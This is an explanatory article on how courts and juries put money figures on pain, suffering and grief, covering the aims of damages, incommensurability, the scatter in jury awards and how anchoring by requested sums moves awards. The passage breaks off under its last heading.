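# AI assistance in valuing pain, suffering and grief

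## What money for pain and grief is meant to do

Nonpecuniary harm is harm other than the loss of money or property, such as pain, a scar, humiliation, the end of a hobby, or grief for a dead child. When one person wrongly injures another, courts in many countries make the injurer pay for this harm as well as for medical bills and lost wages. American lawyers usually call it "noneconomic" harm. English lawyers say "pain, suffering and loss of amenity", where amenity means roughly the ability to do and enjoy what one did before. The award is the sum that a jury, judge or tribunal orders the injurer to pay. These harms have no market price, so somebody has to choose the amount. Some people who need such a figure now ask an AI system for it.

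Damages for pain and suffering make up about half of the total award in some areas of American personal injury law, according to *Putting a Price on Pain-and-Suffering Damages* (Avraham, 2006).

### Which harms count, and who sets the figure

Lawyers sort nonpecuniary harms into categories, or "heads". The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3905A. Physical Pain, Mental Suffering, and Emotional Distress (Noneconomic Damage)* (2025) is the standard wording that the state's judges read to juries. Its list of heads is typical and includes physical pain, mental suffering, grief, humiliation, anxiety and other emotional distress, disfigurement, impairment, inconvenience and lost enjoyment of life. The judge keeps the heads that fit the case, then tells the jurors that "No fixed standard exists" for valuing them in money and that they must rely on the evidence and their common sense. In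 a decision that the Judicial Council quotes, a California court wrote, "There is no market price for a scar or for loss of hearing".

The heads of damage overlap. A pianist with a ruined wrist is in pain, has lost a pleasure and may well be grieving over it, so a court that priced each of those separately would risk paying for the same misery more than once. In *Andrews v. Grand & Toy Alberta Ltd.* (1978), the leading Canadian case, Justice Dickson approved the custom of setting one figure for all the heads together. The legal research service Alexi reproduces the passage.

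At early common law, a claim died with the victim. Legislatures later gave bereaved relatives their own claim but often limited it to the money they had lost. Radin (1993) recounts in *Compensation and Commensurability* that many American states now also let relatives recover for nonpecuniary loss, especially parents who have lost a child's companionship.

In the United States a jury normally sets the figure. The judge can cut it if it "shocks the conscience", and must cut it where a statute imposes a cap. In England, the Court of Appeal held in 1966 that judges should almost always try injury cases without a jury, because juries could not deliver uniform or predictable awards. Tribunals such as the European Court of Human Rights also set figures. Often the injured person and an insurer agree on a sum without a court decision. The UK Supreme Court's *Hassam and another v Rabot and another*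 (2024) reports that people made 62,557 whiplash claims in the last three months of 2023 through a single online portal for small road accident claims. A judge sets the amount when the two sides cannot agree.

### Different purposes, different numbers

The purpose of damages hardly affects the right amount for a financial loss. Someone who loses $1,000 in wages should receive $1,000 whether the aim is to compensate for the loss, insure against it or discourage careless driving. Viscusi (1996), in *Pain and Suffering*, pointed out that for pain these aims usually lead to different sums.

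The official aim is compensation, which means putting the claimant in as good a position as if nobody had done the wrong. Taken literally, that calls for a sum that would leave the claimant indifferent between having both the injury and the money and having neither. Cooter (2003), in *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, called that formula repugnant for the death of a child, and argued that for most parents no such sum exists. Courts tend to fall back on a weaker aim. Justice Dickson wrote in *Andrews* (again in Alexi's excerpt) that money "will serve a useful function in making up for what has been lost". The figure then depends on what money can do for the claimant. Radin noted that if the point is solace, it is hard to justify paying anything to someone in a permanent coma.

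Economists often treat compensation as insurance and ask how much cover for pain and suffering a well-informed person would have bought beforehand. Several of them answer "none". They argue that insurance moves money from good times to bad ones, so if an injury leaves a person less able to enjoy money, it is irrational to pay premiums to have more of it then. They add that nobody seems to sell such policies. *Should Pain-and-Suffering Damages be Abolished from Tort Law* (Avraham 2005) tested the claim in two experimental studies. Participants considered products ranging from $40 roller-skate padding to $800 car tires, each with a possible injury, and stated how much extra they would pay for cover against money losses and for cover against pain and suffering. In each study, 89% bought either both kinds of cover or neither. That is decent evidence against "none", though the prices were only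 stated, and Avraham later conceded that the work had left open how much cover would be right.

Deterrence calls for a different sum, and Cooter showed how to calculate it. American judges have long tested for negligence with the Hand Rule, which compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the reduction in the probability of harm, p, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. A precaution is just worth taking when

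B = p × L.

Cooter reversed this by starting with a precaution that most people agree is reasonable, so that B and p are known, and solving for the loss: L = B / p. If a reasonable person would spend $100 to cut the chance of a fatal accident by 1 in 10,000, damages for a death should be $1 million. In another of Cooter's examples, a worker would pay $15,000 to avoid an extra 1 in 100 chance of dying of lung cancer, which gives $1.5 million. Yet this worker cannot imagine any sum that would be worth certain death. The method puts a price on a small risk and scales it up, so nobody has to say what the death itself is worth. Cooter estimates that sums found this way are several times the average American award in fatal car accident cases, so the choice of purpose can greatly change an award.

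Some people think the money is meant to recognize a wrong. Radin favors a view of payment as "redress", which shows the victim that others take her rights seriously and makes the wrongdoer give up something that matters. Money can do this because people care about it, and the amount need not equal the harm in value. This view explains why an award should be substantial but gives little guidance on how large it should be. It also makes the award similar to punishment, and ordinary damages are not supposed to punish.

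A badly broken wrist can illustrate these aims, using invented numbers. If reasonable people would spend $30 to cut the risk of such a break by 1 in 1,000, the deterrence figure is $30,000. If the same people would buy no insurance against the pain, the insurance figure is zero. A keen tennis player might need $5,000 to take up another pastime. The redress figure is whatever amount the community would regard as taking the matter seriously, and it could reasonably be higher if the driver was drunk, even though the injury is the same.

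### No common unit, but still a ranking

Literal compensation is problematic because money and pain may be incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. The word comes from Greek geometry. The diagonal of a square is longer than its side, but no ratio of whole numbers expresses how much longer. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, applies the idea to values. Two values are incommensurable if they cannot both be measured on the same cardinal scale, which is a scale with units, like a thermometer's. Sunstein (1994), in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law*, defended incommensurability in law, along with the separate claim that human values do not reduce to a single master value.

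People regularly trade money against other things, and philosophers disagree about what that proves. Radin adapts an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A man can earn $100,000 more by taking a job in a distant city, but he would lose his wife's company. If he goes, does he value her company at less than $100,000? The philosopher James Griffin thinks choices like this show that there must be a scale that measures both money and companionship. Raz disagrees, because people in our culture do not understand such a choice as a sale. Radin asked law students, who were split, and knew of no argument that changed anyone's mind. Radin's intuitions are with Raz. The disagreement matters a good deal for damages, because the deterrence calculation infers prices from such choices.

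Two things can be comparable even if they share no common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) reserves "incomparable" for the stronger claim that two things stand in no ranking relation at all. The standard example is again from Raz, who used "incommensurable" in this stronger sense. A person must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. They do not seem equal either, because a slightly better legal career would then be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. Raz concluded that the careers cannot be compared. Others think "better" is vague here. Chang holds that the two are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

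Some pairs of injuries, such as chronic back pain and the loss of smell, may be as hard to compare as the two careers, but most pairs that a court meets are easier. Paraplegia is clearly worse than a broken wrist, and American insurance regulators long ago drew up a nine-step severity scale that runs from fright without physical damage to death. Radin saw the appeal of that scale but noted that putting death at the top is debatable, since some things may be worse.

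However, ranking injuries does not determine how large the awards should be or how far apart. Awards of $20,000 for the wrist and $400,000 for the paraplegia fit the ranking, but so do awards of $2,000 and $4 million, or $300,000 and $310,000.

Before 2021, English common law awarded £2,450 for a whiplash injury lasting up to three months and £4,350 to £7,890 for one lasting 18 to 24 months. Regulations then replaced those sums with £240 and £4,215. Both systems pay more for the longer injury. But although the injuries were the same, the award for the longer one went from roughly two to three times the award for the shorter one to almost eighteen times.

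Courts fill the gap with convention. The UK Supreme Court explained that in England, consistency comes from a "scale of values" that past decisions established and that reflects what judges consider fair to claimants, defendants and society. The 2021 edition of the guidelines that summarize this scale ranged from a few hundred pounds for minor cuts and bruises to £403,990 for the gravest injuries. Canada's Supreme Court set a ceiling of $100,000 in 1978 in *Andrews*, where Justice Dickson wrote that such an award must "of necessity be arbitrary or conventional". Soon afterwards, a trial judge awarded one man $135,000, considering his circumstances exceptional, but as a *Case Comment* in the McGill Law Journal relates, the appeal court cut the sum to the ceiling and the Supreme Court upheld its limit.

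### Four things a figure can mean

Someone who asks what a badly broken wrist is worth may get any of four kinds of answer, which look alike because each is a sum of money. The amounts below are invented.

| Kind of figure | What it gives | An answer about the wrist | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted award | What a given court would probably order | "A judge here would probably order about £18,000." | Compare it with the eventual award, or with awards in similar cases |
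| Scheduled amount | What an official tariff or guideline lists | "The guideline range for this fracture is £12,000 to £20,000." | Look it up |
| Welfare estimate | A measured loss of wellbeing or health, converted into money | "She lost the equivalent of a tenth of a healthy year. At £60,000 a year, that is £6,000." | Check the measurement, then argue about the £60,000 |
| Own valuation | The speaker's judgement of what the harm is worth | "I think £40,000 would be fair." | Ask for reasons; no record settles it |

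All four answers could be sound at once. The errors come from presenting one as another. An accurate forecast of what a stingy court will award is a low number, but it is not evidence that the wrist injury matters little. A scheduled amount can be even further from any measure of the loss. Legal Futures' *Supreme Court rejects appeals in whiplash mixed-injuries case* quotes Lord Burrows, who wrote the judgment in *Hassam*, as saying that the £240 whiplash tariff is "not aiming for full compensation".

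Welfare estimates depend on two choices that measurement can't settle, although these estimates look the most scientific of the four. Someone has to decide what to measure and how much money to assign to each unit, such as a quality-adjusted life year (a year in full health, or a longer time in worse health that counts as equal to it). A happiness survey would miss part of the loss if, as *Pain and suffering awards* (2008) argues, people legitimately care about more than how they feel, for instance about what they are able to do. The paper concludes that compensation for some conditions should therefore exceed what the felt pain alone would justify.

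A jury's verdict is the jury's own valuation, and it has the force of law. A lawyer's advance guess at that verdict is a predicted award. A single award can combine lookup and judgement. In one of the two cases in *Hassam*, the district judge took £1,390 for a whiplash injury from the statutory tariff, assessed the claimant's injured knees at £2,500 under the common law, and then deducted £790 because the two sums partly covered the same suffering, which left a total of £3,100.

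### Noise, bias and like cases

Suppose five juries hear the same wrist case and award $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000. The scatter among them is noise: variation between judgements of the same case that nothing relevant in the case explains. Bias is an average error in one direction, measured against a stated standard. If the right award were $55,000, these juries, who average $40,000, would have a bias of minus $15,000. The two combine in a simple way when one squares the errors:

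average squared error = bias² + variance.

With amounts in thousands of dollars, that is 225 + 200 = 425. If all five juries had awarded $40,000, there would be no noise, but the bias would be the same.

Anyone can measure noise without knowing the right answer, by giving the same case to several people and comparing their answers. Measuring bias requires a standard, and people disagree about what the standard for nonpecuniary harm should be. The $55,000 might come from past awards, a deterrence calculation or a sense of fairness, and the same juries' awards could be too low by one standard and too high by another.

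Some differences between awards are justified rather than noise. English judges give more, within a range, to a claimant who can no longer do something she used to enjoy, so a violinist may properly receive more for a wrist injury than someone with no such pursuit. Other differences are harder to classify. Radin mentions that American awards had been higher for pain after medical malpractice than after car accidents, and asks whether that pattern should become a rule or be corrected. Someone has to decide which factors are relevant before anyone can say how much of the variation is noise.

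The complaint that awards vary too much for similar injuries rests on a principle that lawyers and economists call horizontal equity, which holds that similar injuries should bring similar awards. Whether awards do vary too much is a question of evidence. Avraham observes that horizontal equity cannot be the only goal, because abolishing damages altogether would achieve it perfectly. Worse injuries should also bring larger awards, by a sensible margin. A rule that paid every claimant $10,000 would eliminate variation in awards, but it would pay the same for a sprained thumb as for paraplegia.

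## Why juries award different sums for similar injuries

Randall Bovbjerg, Frank Sloan and James Blumstein did the classic study of how widely American jury awards vary, *Valuing Life and Limb in Tort* (1989). They gathered 898 personal injury cases that had gone to juries in Florida and Kansas City, and coded each injury on the insurance regulators' nine-step severity scale. *An Exploration of “Noneconomic” Damages in Civil Jury Awards* (Kritzer, Liu and Vidmar, 2014) reports that the median award in these cases was $82,000 and the mean was $490,000. The mean is about six times the median because a few very large awards raise it.

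In the awards that Bovbjerg and colleagues studied, the severity of the injury explained about two-fifths of the variation, more than any other factor. Other factors explained another fifth. The researchers suspected that unreliable juries caused most of the unexplained two-fifths.

Awards rose with the severity of the injury, except that awards for deaths were usually lower than those for the gravest injuries. But awards also varied widely within the same severity level. Avraham reports that those for the most serious permanent injuries ranged from about $147,000 to $18.1 million, so the largest was more than 120 times the smallest.

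Much of that range may have little to do with suffering, because these awards also covered medical bills and lost earnings. One Cook County jury awarded $17.07 million for a birth injury that caused severe cerebral palsy and quadriplegia, and about four-fifths of the award was for care and other financial losses. Another jury in the county awarded $814,444 for a serious staph infection, including only $39,444 for medical expenses.

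Verdict records often give only the total award, so Bovbjerg and colleagues subtracted the economic loss and treated the remainder as compensation for nonpecuniary harm. This method gives the wrong figure whenever the jury's estimate of the economic loss differs from the one subtracted. Suppose a claimant asks for $8,500 in medical costs, and the jury accepts only $3,000 of that but awards $20,000 in all. Subtraction gives $11,500 for pain, although the jury meant to award $17,000 for it.

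Juries also see an unusual selection of cases. Kritzer and colleagues cite a study of malpractice claims from the 1970s in which about 7% went to trial, and plaintiffs won 28% of those trials.

Awards from a single disaster are somewhat easier to compare. Avraham cites a report on ten awards for nonpecuniary harm to victims of the Korean Air Line disaster, the shooting down of a passenger jet in 1983. The awards ranged from zero to $1.4 million, though the victims and their families had suffered different losses.

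### One trial, a thousand jurors

Court records can't show what a second jury would have done with the same case, so Diamond, Saks and Landsman (*Juror Judgments about Liability and Damages*, 1998) showed the same trial to 1,042 adults eligible for jury service in Cook County, Illinois. The adults watched a video of about two and a half hours in which actors performed a product liability trial. Thomas Boyd, a plasterer, claimed that dust from a fireproofing material had damaged his lungs. The manufacturer blamed his smoking. The researchers varied the strength of Boyd's case and the point at which jurors heard evidence about punishing the company, but the injury was essentially the same in every version.

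Each juror first wrote down a private verdict. About half (51%) sided with Boyd, and 470 of those jurors gave separate figures for economic loss and for pain and suffering. The standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, was 138% of the mean for economic loss and 313% for pain and suffering. A few huge awards inflated both percentages. When the researchers lowered the top 3% of awards to the level just below them, the percentages fell to 75% and 154%, so jurors still disagreed about twice as much over pain and suffering as over economic loss.

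The likely reason is that jurors could calculate the money losses from testimony. Witnesses put Boyd's lost wages at about $300,000, his past medical costs at $18,500 and his future medical costs at about $4,000 a year for the roughly 16 years he had left to live. These add up to $382,500, which was also the juries' median economic award. No expert testified about a sum for pain, and Wissler and Saks found in *Instructing Jurors on General Damages in Personal Injury Cases* (2000) that jury instructions give little guidance on one.

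Awards were also lopsided in the mock trial reported in *Diverging Decisions?*, where 119 jurors who had found for the plaintiff or were uncertain gave sums from zero to $1 million. The median was $10,000, and the standard deviation was $131,544, almost three times the mean. Eight of these jurors found for the plaintiff but awarded nothing. Some of the spread may be due to the experiment's design, because jurors followed different verdict procedures.

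Trial lawyers put a lot of effort into picking generous jurors. Diamond and colleagues asked their jurors about 21 things before the trial, including age, sex, race, income, politics, smoking and attitudes to lawsuits and big business. The answers helped a little in predicting which jurors would side with Boyd. Combined with the version of the trial each juror saw, they predicted 67% of the verdicts correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The answers were almost no help in predicting the size of the award.

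Before the trial, the jurors had stated the smallest and largest sums they thought would compensate a car accident victim for blindness, the loss of the writing arm, the loss of bowel control, and facial scarring. Jurors who named large sums tended to award Boyd more, and this was the one measure that consistently predicted their awards. They may just have been staying consistent with what they had written earlier that day, but the result suggests that people have a personal scale for pricing injuries that has little to do with their politics or background.

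### What deliberation does to the scatter

Real juries decide as a group, which should cancel out some of the differences between individual jurors. Diamond and colleagues put 720 of their jurors into 120 juries of six. The table compares the awards of the 24 juries that gave damages with the figures that members who favored an award had earlier chosen privately. The researchers again trimmed the most extreme private figures.

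| Kind of loss | Who decided | Median | Mean | Standard deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Jurors alone | $343,000 | $374,431 | 84% |
| Economic | Juries | $382,500 | $412,491 | 78% |
| Pain and suffering | Jurors alone | $100,000 | $291,660 | 179% |
| Pain and suffering | Juries | $162,500 | $486,097 | 147% |

Deliberation reduced the relative spread for pain and suffering, but not by much. There were 97 of these jurors, or about four per jury. Averaging four independent figures per jury would have halved the spread to about 90%. The actual spread after deliberation was 147%, and the average award rose by two-thirds. These numbers are rough because there were only 24 juries, but deliberation clearly reduced disagreement much less than simple averaging would have.

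Juries' awards can vary less than individual jurors' awards when the loss can be calculated. In an earlier experiment that Diamond and colleagues mention, 411 jurors on 70 juries set damages for an antitrust violation, an illegal restraint on competition that causes a financial loss. The relative spread fell from 82% among jurors to 45% among juries. The researchers suspect that jurors who lack reference points for pain have trouble pooling their estimates. They also recommend returning to juries of twelve, because a group of six is more likely to be unusual.

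Variation in awards also affects people who never go to court, since most claims settle and both sides bargain over what a jury might do. Avraham reports the standard worry that unpredictable awards make it harder to agree on a sum, and adds that insurers charge firms extra when they can't estimate a risk well. But at a New York University discussion that Geistfeld (1996) summarized in *Improving Jury Decisionmaking*, one participant argued that judges can use the prospect of a large award to push a stubborn defendant into settling. Another pointed out that one could test whether unpredictability prevents settlements by comparing settlement rates in cases with and without claims for pain and suffering.

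### From a rating to a sum

In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein offered an explanation for why awards vary. Their experiment was about punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant. They gave 899 people short accounts of lawsuits in which a company had injured somebody. In one, a small child swallowed a large number of allergy pills because the bottle had a poor safety cap.

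The participants learned that the company already had to pay compensation. One group then rated how outrageous its behavior was on a scale from 0 to 6, another rated how severely to punish the company on the same scale, and a third named a sum in dollars.

People agreed well on the ratings, especially those for punishment. Men and women, and richer and poorer participants, ranked the cases in much the same order. The dollar amounts for any given case varied widely, but people agreed much more about which cases should get larger sums.

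The sums differ because the dollar scale starts at zero and has no upper limit, and nobody tells participants what sum counts as severe. A rating from 0 to 6, by contrast, has a top, and everybody knows roughly what a 5 means. With dollars, each person has to pick a starting point, which affects every later answer. Psychologists had seen the same thing in experiments where people described the brightness of a light with any number they liked. The participants roughly agreed that one light was twice as bright as another, but one person would call the two lights 5 and 10 and another would call them 50 and 100.

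A simple model captures this:

award = juror's personal scale × severity of the case.

Suppose that three jurors agree completely about the severity of injuries. The first would award $10,000 for a broken wrist, $50,000 for a chronic back injury and $400,000 for paraplegia. The second would award three times as much for each injury, or $30,000, $150,000 and $1.2 million. The third would award ten times as much as the first, or $100,000, $500,000 and $4 million. Although all three keep the same proportions between injuries, the third juror would award more for a chronic back injury than the first would for paraplegia.

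Jurors valuing pain and suffering should also face the problem of choosing a personal scale, since the dollar scale is the same, with no upper limit and no reference point. The simulation with Thomas Boyd supports this, because the amounts a juror assigned to other injuries were the only consistent predictor of the award.

The agreement on ratings is less certain to carry over to injuries. Kahneman and colleagues' participants judged a company's conduct, and people may agree more about what is outrageous than about whether deafness is worse than losing a leg. Avraham cites a 1997 study by Roselle Wissler and colleagues in which people's own ratings of an injury's severity predicted their awards better than the nine-step scale did. People's ratings therefore matter to the sums they choose, but this doesn't prove that they agree on the ratings. Compensation cases also give jurors some numbers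 to use as a rough guide, such as medical bills, so the punitive experiment doesn't show exactly how much awards for pain vary.

### How a juror arrives at a number

Hans (2014), in *What’s It Worth?*, describes a model of the process that Hans built with the psychologist Valerie Reyna. It rests on a theory that people store information in two forms, the exact details and a rough "gist", and mostly rely on the gist when they decide. In the model, a juror:

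1. builds a story out of the evidence, the characters of the two sides and general knowledge of the world
2. decides whether the defendant is responsible
3. decides whether the plaintiff deserves damages at all
4. judges whether the damages should be low, medium or high
5. looks for a number that feels low, medium or high in this context.

Hans notes that real jurors probably go back and forth between the steps. The important claim is that, in the last step, jurors make up a sum when the court asks for one, rather than recalling a value for a wrist injury that they already have in mind. They use the "going rate" if they have relevant experience, and otherwise numbers from the case or numbers that mean something in everyday life. A sum that a lawyer has mentioned is an obvious candidate.

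Some commentators call this final step of choosing a dollar amount erratic. Hans disagrees, because each juror reaches the number in an understandable way. Both views can be right, since each juror can have a sensible reason for a number while the award still depends on who serves on the jury. For example, one juror may settle on $50,000 because it is a year's pay, and another on $1 million because people often say "a million dollars" to mean a lot of money.

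One result fits the model poorly. Diamond and colleagues also asked their jurors how much a person must earn to be wealthy. If jurors translate "high" into dollars through a general sense of what a lot of money is, their answers should have predicted their awards. The answers didn't do so consistently, although the dollar amounts jurors gave for other injuries did. Perhaps people have a sense of what injuries bring in court that is separate from their sense of salaries. This is one question about one trial, so it is only weak evidence against the model.

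Judges are more likely than jurors to know what similar injuries usually receive. *Decisionmaking About General Damages* (Wissler, Hart and Saks, 1999) compared jurors, judges and lawyers. It began from an earlier survey in which Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided 8,000 civil and criminal cases that were tried by jury. In personal injury cases, judge and jury agreed on who should win 79% of the time, and when they disagreed, juries were no more likely than judges to favor the plaintiff. When juries awarded damages, they gave on average 20% more than the judge would have.

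That modest gap undercuts the view that juries are wildly generous, but it concerns the average award, not how much awards vary for similar injuries. Judges have more experience than jurors, but as Diamond and colleagues point out, a judge sitting alone has nobody to pool opinions with.

### When different sums are right

Some of the apparent inconsistency comes from how researchers sort injuries. Step six of the regulators' scale includes deafness and the loss of a limb, an eye or one kidney. Nobody would expect a jury to award the same sum for all four. Diamond and colleagues add that a researcher would code a dancer's injured leg and a violinist's injured leg identically.

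The plaintiff's age also matters. Avraham compares a twenty-year-old who will live with an injury for sixty years to a sixty-year-old who will live with it for twenty, and notes that many studies of award variation leave age out. Jury instructions also differ between states. Some tell juries to compensate for disfigurement and others don't mention it, so two juries that both follow the law could award different sums for the same scar.

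Several participants in the New York University discussion disputed that awards vary too much. They argued that a study finding different awards for the same type of injury does not show this unless it accounts for the features of each case that properly affect the award. Even participants who thought awards did vary too much admitted that the available categories were too crude to settle the question.

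Their argument is sound for court records, but it can't explain the Boyd experiment. Jurors in that experiment all saw the same case, a plasterer with a lung condition, yet the standard deviation of their awards for pain was well above the mean.

Hans defends variation on different grounds, arguing that an award expresses what a community thinks an injury is worth, given who was hurt, who did it and how. The law has juries set awards for this purpose. Hans quotes Kalven, who wrote that there is "no standard man" in the law of damages and that juries must price harm case by case. Other scholars, including George Priest, think juries rarely get to express community values because they spend most of their time on ordinary matters. Priest calculated that Cook County juries spent over half their time on routine damages such as fractures, sprains and whiplash. Hans replies that even a whiplash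 award reflects a community's judgement, since the jury is deciding how much money to move from one person to another.

Differences in local values are a good argument for letting awards differ between places. If people in a farming county think a crushed hand is worth more than people in a city do, applying a national average would erase that difference. The argument is much weaker for two juries from the same place. Diamond and colleagues drew all their jurors from one county. If that community had a single view of what Boyd's suffering was worth, most of the juries chose a different amount, and the median award of many juries would be a better guide to the community's view than any one jury's award.

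Hans could answer that members of a community disagree, and that a jury reflects the views of whichever members serve on it. Diamond and colleagues partly accept this. They think some variation is a reasonable response to an ambiguous case, but they find it troubling that six different jurors might have reached a different outcome. A plaintiff can hardly tell whether an award differs from others because of honest disagreement or random error.

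### Separating noise from real differences

To measure noise properly, a researcher would need several juries to hear each of many cases. The total variation then splits into two parts:

variance of awards = variance between the cases' average awards + average variance within cases.

Some of the variation in awards reflects differences between cases, which may or may not be good reasons for paying different sums. The rest is noise between juries. Courts normally try a case only once, so noise in their records is mixed with the effects of relevant details that nobody wrote down. The unexplained two-fifths of the variation in the Florida and Kansas City data is therefore an upper limit on the noise in those awards, and the true figure could be a good deal lower.

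A study limited to court records would need to separate compensation for nonpecuniary harm from the rest of the award. It would also need the claimant's age, how long the pain will last, and what the injury stopped the person from doing, because a single severity score omits these details. It should compare cases with the same jury instructions and jury size, adjust for inflation, and use the jury's original figure. One participant in the New York University discussion observed that awards judges have already reduced probably understate how much juries disagree.

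Other influences need recording because they can change awards when they shouldn't. Avraham lists the plaintiff's legal fees, the defendant's insurance, whether the defendant is a company, and the sum the plaintiff's lawyer recommends. Blame is another influence. Hans cites an experiment in which people set higher damages for a harm when someone had caused it on purpose. A study that simply adjusts for these influences will make the awards look more orderly than they are. A better test is to film two versions of the same trial that differ in one detail, such as the plaintiff's race or the defendant's insurance, and see whether the award changes.

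## How a requested amount moves the award

Researchers have often tested how the sum a plaintiff's lawyer asks for affects the award. In the 1950s, the Chicago Jury Project played recordings of a car accident trial to serving jurors and varied the amount requested. The more the plaintiff asked for, the more the jurors awarded, as Campbell, Chao and Robertson (2017) recount in *Time Is Money*.

Psychologists call this anchoring. An anchor is a number that people see before making a judgement and that pulls their judgement towards it. The number can be irrelevant to the question. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people got a random number from a wheel of fortune and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Those who got a higher number gave higher estimates. The psychology chapter *Anchoring effect* lists similar results for price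 estimates, negotiations, the average temperature in Antarctica and the likelihood of nuclear war.

### Why a number has this effect

Psychologists agree more about whether anchoring happens than about why. Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1974 that people start from the number they are given and adjust it, but stop too early, at the first answer they can accept. A juror who thinks a $5 million request absurd might come down to $1 million, the first sum that seems tolerable. If no amount had been requested, the same juror might have been content with $200,000.

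Another explanation, which Brewer and Chapman (2003) call the selective-accessibility model, is that the requested amount affects which thoughts come to mind. To consider whether a back injury could be worth $5 million, a juror has to imagine an injury that bad, with sleepless nights and grandchildren the plaintiff can no longer lift. Those thoughts are still fresh when the juror picks a sum.

A request may also give jurors a reference point, which the dollar scale lacks. If a lawyer asks for $5 million, jurors may conclude that awards in such cases are normally in the millions. The choice of unit can also matter. Campbell and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jeffrey Rachlinski and colleagues asked judges to sentence the same offender, with half the judges using years and half using months. Those using years gave an average sentence of 9.7 years, while those using months gave an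 average of 66.4 months, or about five and a half years.

Lawyers know more than jurors about what injuries usually bring, so a juror who gives some weight to a lawyer's figure isn't necessarily making a mistake. But this can't fully explain why requests move awards, because even irrelevant numbers influence people's estimates. In one experiment, the number on a wheel of fortune affected people's guesses about the percentage of African countries in the United Nations.

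A requested amount could influence the same juror in more than one way, and how to counter it depends on which way it works. The other side can remove the request's effect by discrediting it if jurors treat it as information, but not if the number has already changed what they are thinking about.

### Very large requests, and attempts to answer them

Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein published the best-known experiment on injury awards, *The More You Ask For, the More You Get*, in 1996. The requests in it ranged from $100 to $1 billion. Campbell and colleagues report that both absurdly low and absurdly high requests moved verdicts towards the amount requested.

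Trial lawyers worry that a greedy request will offend the jury, and there is some evidence for that. Campbell and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Mollie Marti and Roselle Wissler as suggesting that absurdly high requests lower damages. This is hard to turn into a rule because a sum that sounds absurd for a sore neck may sound modest for paraplegia.

Campbell and colleagues doubt the result because of an earlier experiment of their own, published in 2016. They showed mock jurors a shortened malpractice trial in which the plaintiff asked for either $250,000 or $5 million for nonpecuniary harm. The defendant's lawyer did one of three things:

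- suggested that any award should be only $50,000
- ignored the request
- attacked it as outrageous.

The researchers then combined each juror's answers with those of eleven others, picked at random, to simulate juries of twelve.

The $5 million request lost the plaintiff some credibility, as jurors were slightly less likely to find the doctor negligent. But it raised awards so much that the plaintiff still gained substantially on average. The defendant's choice of response made some difference when the request was $250,000, but no response worked well when it was $5 million. This is hard to reconcile with the view that jurors simply treat a request as information, because attacking a wildly inflated figure should then have removed most of its influence.

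The experiment also tested defense lawyers' common fear that naming a lower figure sounds like admitting fault. Jurors who heard the $50,000 figure were no more likely to find the doctor negligent. Offering a figure therefore seems to do a defendant little harm, though it may not help much.

### Five million dollars, or five million minutes

Some lawyers build up a large request from a small sum, such as $10 for every hour of pain, instead of asking for the total outright. American lawyers call this a "per diem" argument. Campbell and colleagues counted 24 jurisdictions that let lawyers both name a total and support it with such a calculation, nine that allow only the total, two that let lawyers count units of time but not turn them into dollars, and four that allow neither a total nor a calculation. The Supreme Court of Illinois objected that the arithmetic creates "an illusion of certainty",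 and New Hampshire's pointed out that a lawyer can reach any total by choosing the hourly rate.

These courts were guessing how jurors react. Bradley McAuliff and Bornstein tested the effect of such requests on 180 people eligible for jury service, who read about an injury that brought two years of pain. Some read a request for a lump sum of $175,000. Others read a request for almost the same total, expressed as $10 an hour, $240 a day or $7,300 a month, and a control group read no request.

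The hourly rate and the lump sum produced the largest awards. Behrens, Silverman and Appel (2021), in *Summation Anchoring*, report a median of about $150,000 for each and a mean of $61,257 with no request, though comparing medians with a mean is rough. The monthly rate came to the same total but did not produce larger awards than no request. McAuliff and Bornstein suspected that jurors heard $10 an hour as an ordinary wage but $7,300 a month as a lot compared with their own earnings.

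In a more realistic experiment in 2017, Campbell and colleagues recruited 732 people online to watch a video of a malpractice trial, which lasted about 40 minutes. A doctor had sent a patient with back pain home with over-the-counter medicine instead of ordering a scan, and the patient was now permanently disabled, with about 9.5 years left to live. The versions of the video differed only in a few sentences of the plaintiff's closing argument. In some versions the lawyer asked for $5 million, and in some the lawyer calculated that the patient would spend 4,979,520 minutes in pain. In one version the lawyer did both, presenting the request as a dollar a minute, and in one the lawyer did neither.

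| Closing argument | Jurors who found for the plaintiff | Median award | Mean award | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million and the minutes | 61.1% | $1,000,000 | $2,042,006 | $1,835,123 |
| $5 million only | 50.8% | $1,000,000 | $1,887,500 | $1,702,147 |
| The minutes only | 56.6% | $275,000 | $714,317 | $1,119,861 |
| Neither | 51.1% | $225,000 | $473,489 | $710,552 |

The amounts cover only jurors who found for the plaintiff, and the researchers counted the few awards above $5 million as exactly $5 million.

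One sentence asking for $5 million roughly quadrupled the award. Counting minutes added an estimated $195,963, about 40% of what jurors awarded without either argument, but this effect was not statistically significant. Campbell and colleagues describe the result as no effect, though they acknowledge that the experiment had too few participants to confirm an effect of that size. It is safer to conclude that counting minutes matters much less than asking for a dollar amount, but may matter somewhat.

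Both arguments gave jurors a number close to five million, but only the one with a dollar sign had a large effect. A number may need to be a possible answer to the question of how much to pay before it strongly anchors a juror's decision.

Counting the minutes did make jurors more likely to find the doctor negligent. Combining the versions, 59% of jurors who heard the calculation found negligence, compared with 51% of those who didn't. This is odd, because how long the patient suffered has no bearing on whether the doctor was careless. Campbell and colleagues don't know why it happened, but they suggest that people may respond well to any justification. In an old experiment, 60% of people let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier, but over 90% did so when the stranger added "because I have to make copies".

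The $5 million request also reduced the spread of jurors' awards relative to the mean, with the standard deviation falling from about 150% of the mean to about 90%. In dollars, the standard deviation more than doubled. Either figure could be used to measure consistency, but neither shows whether the awards were closer to the right amount.

### Real jurors object to the request

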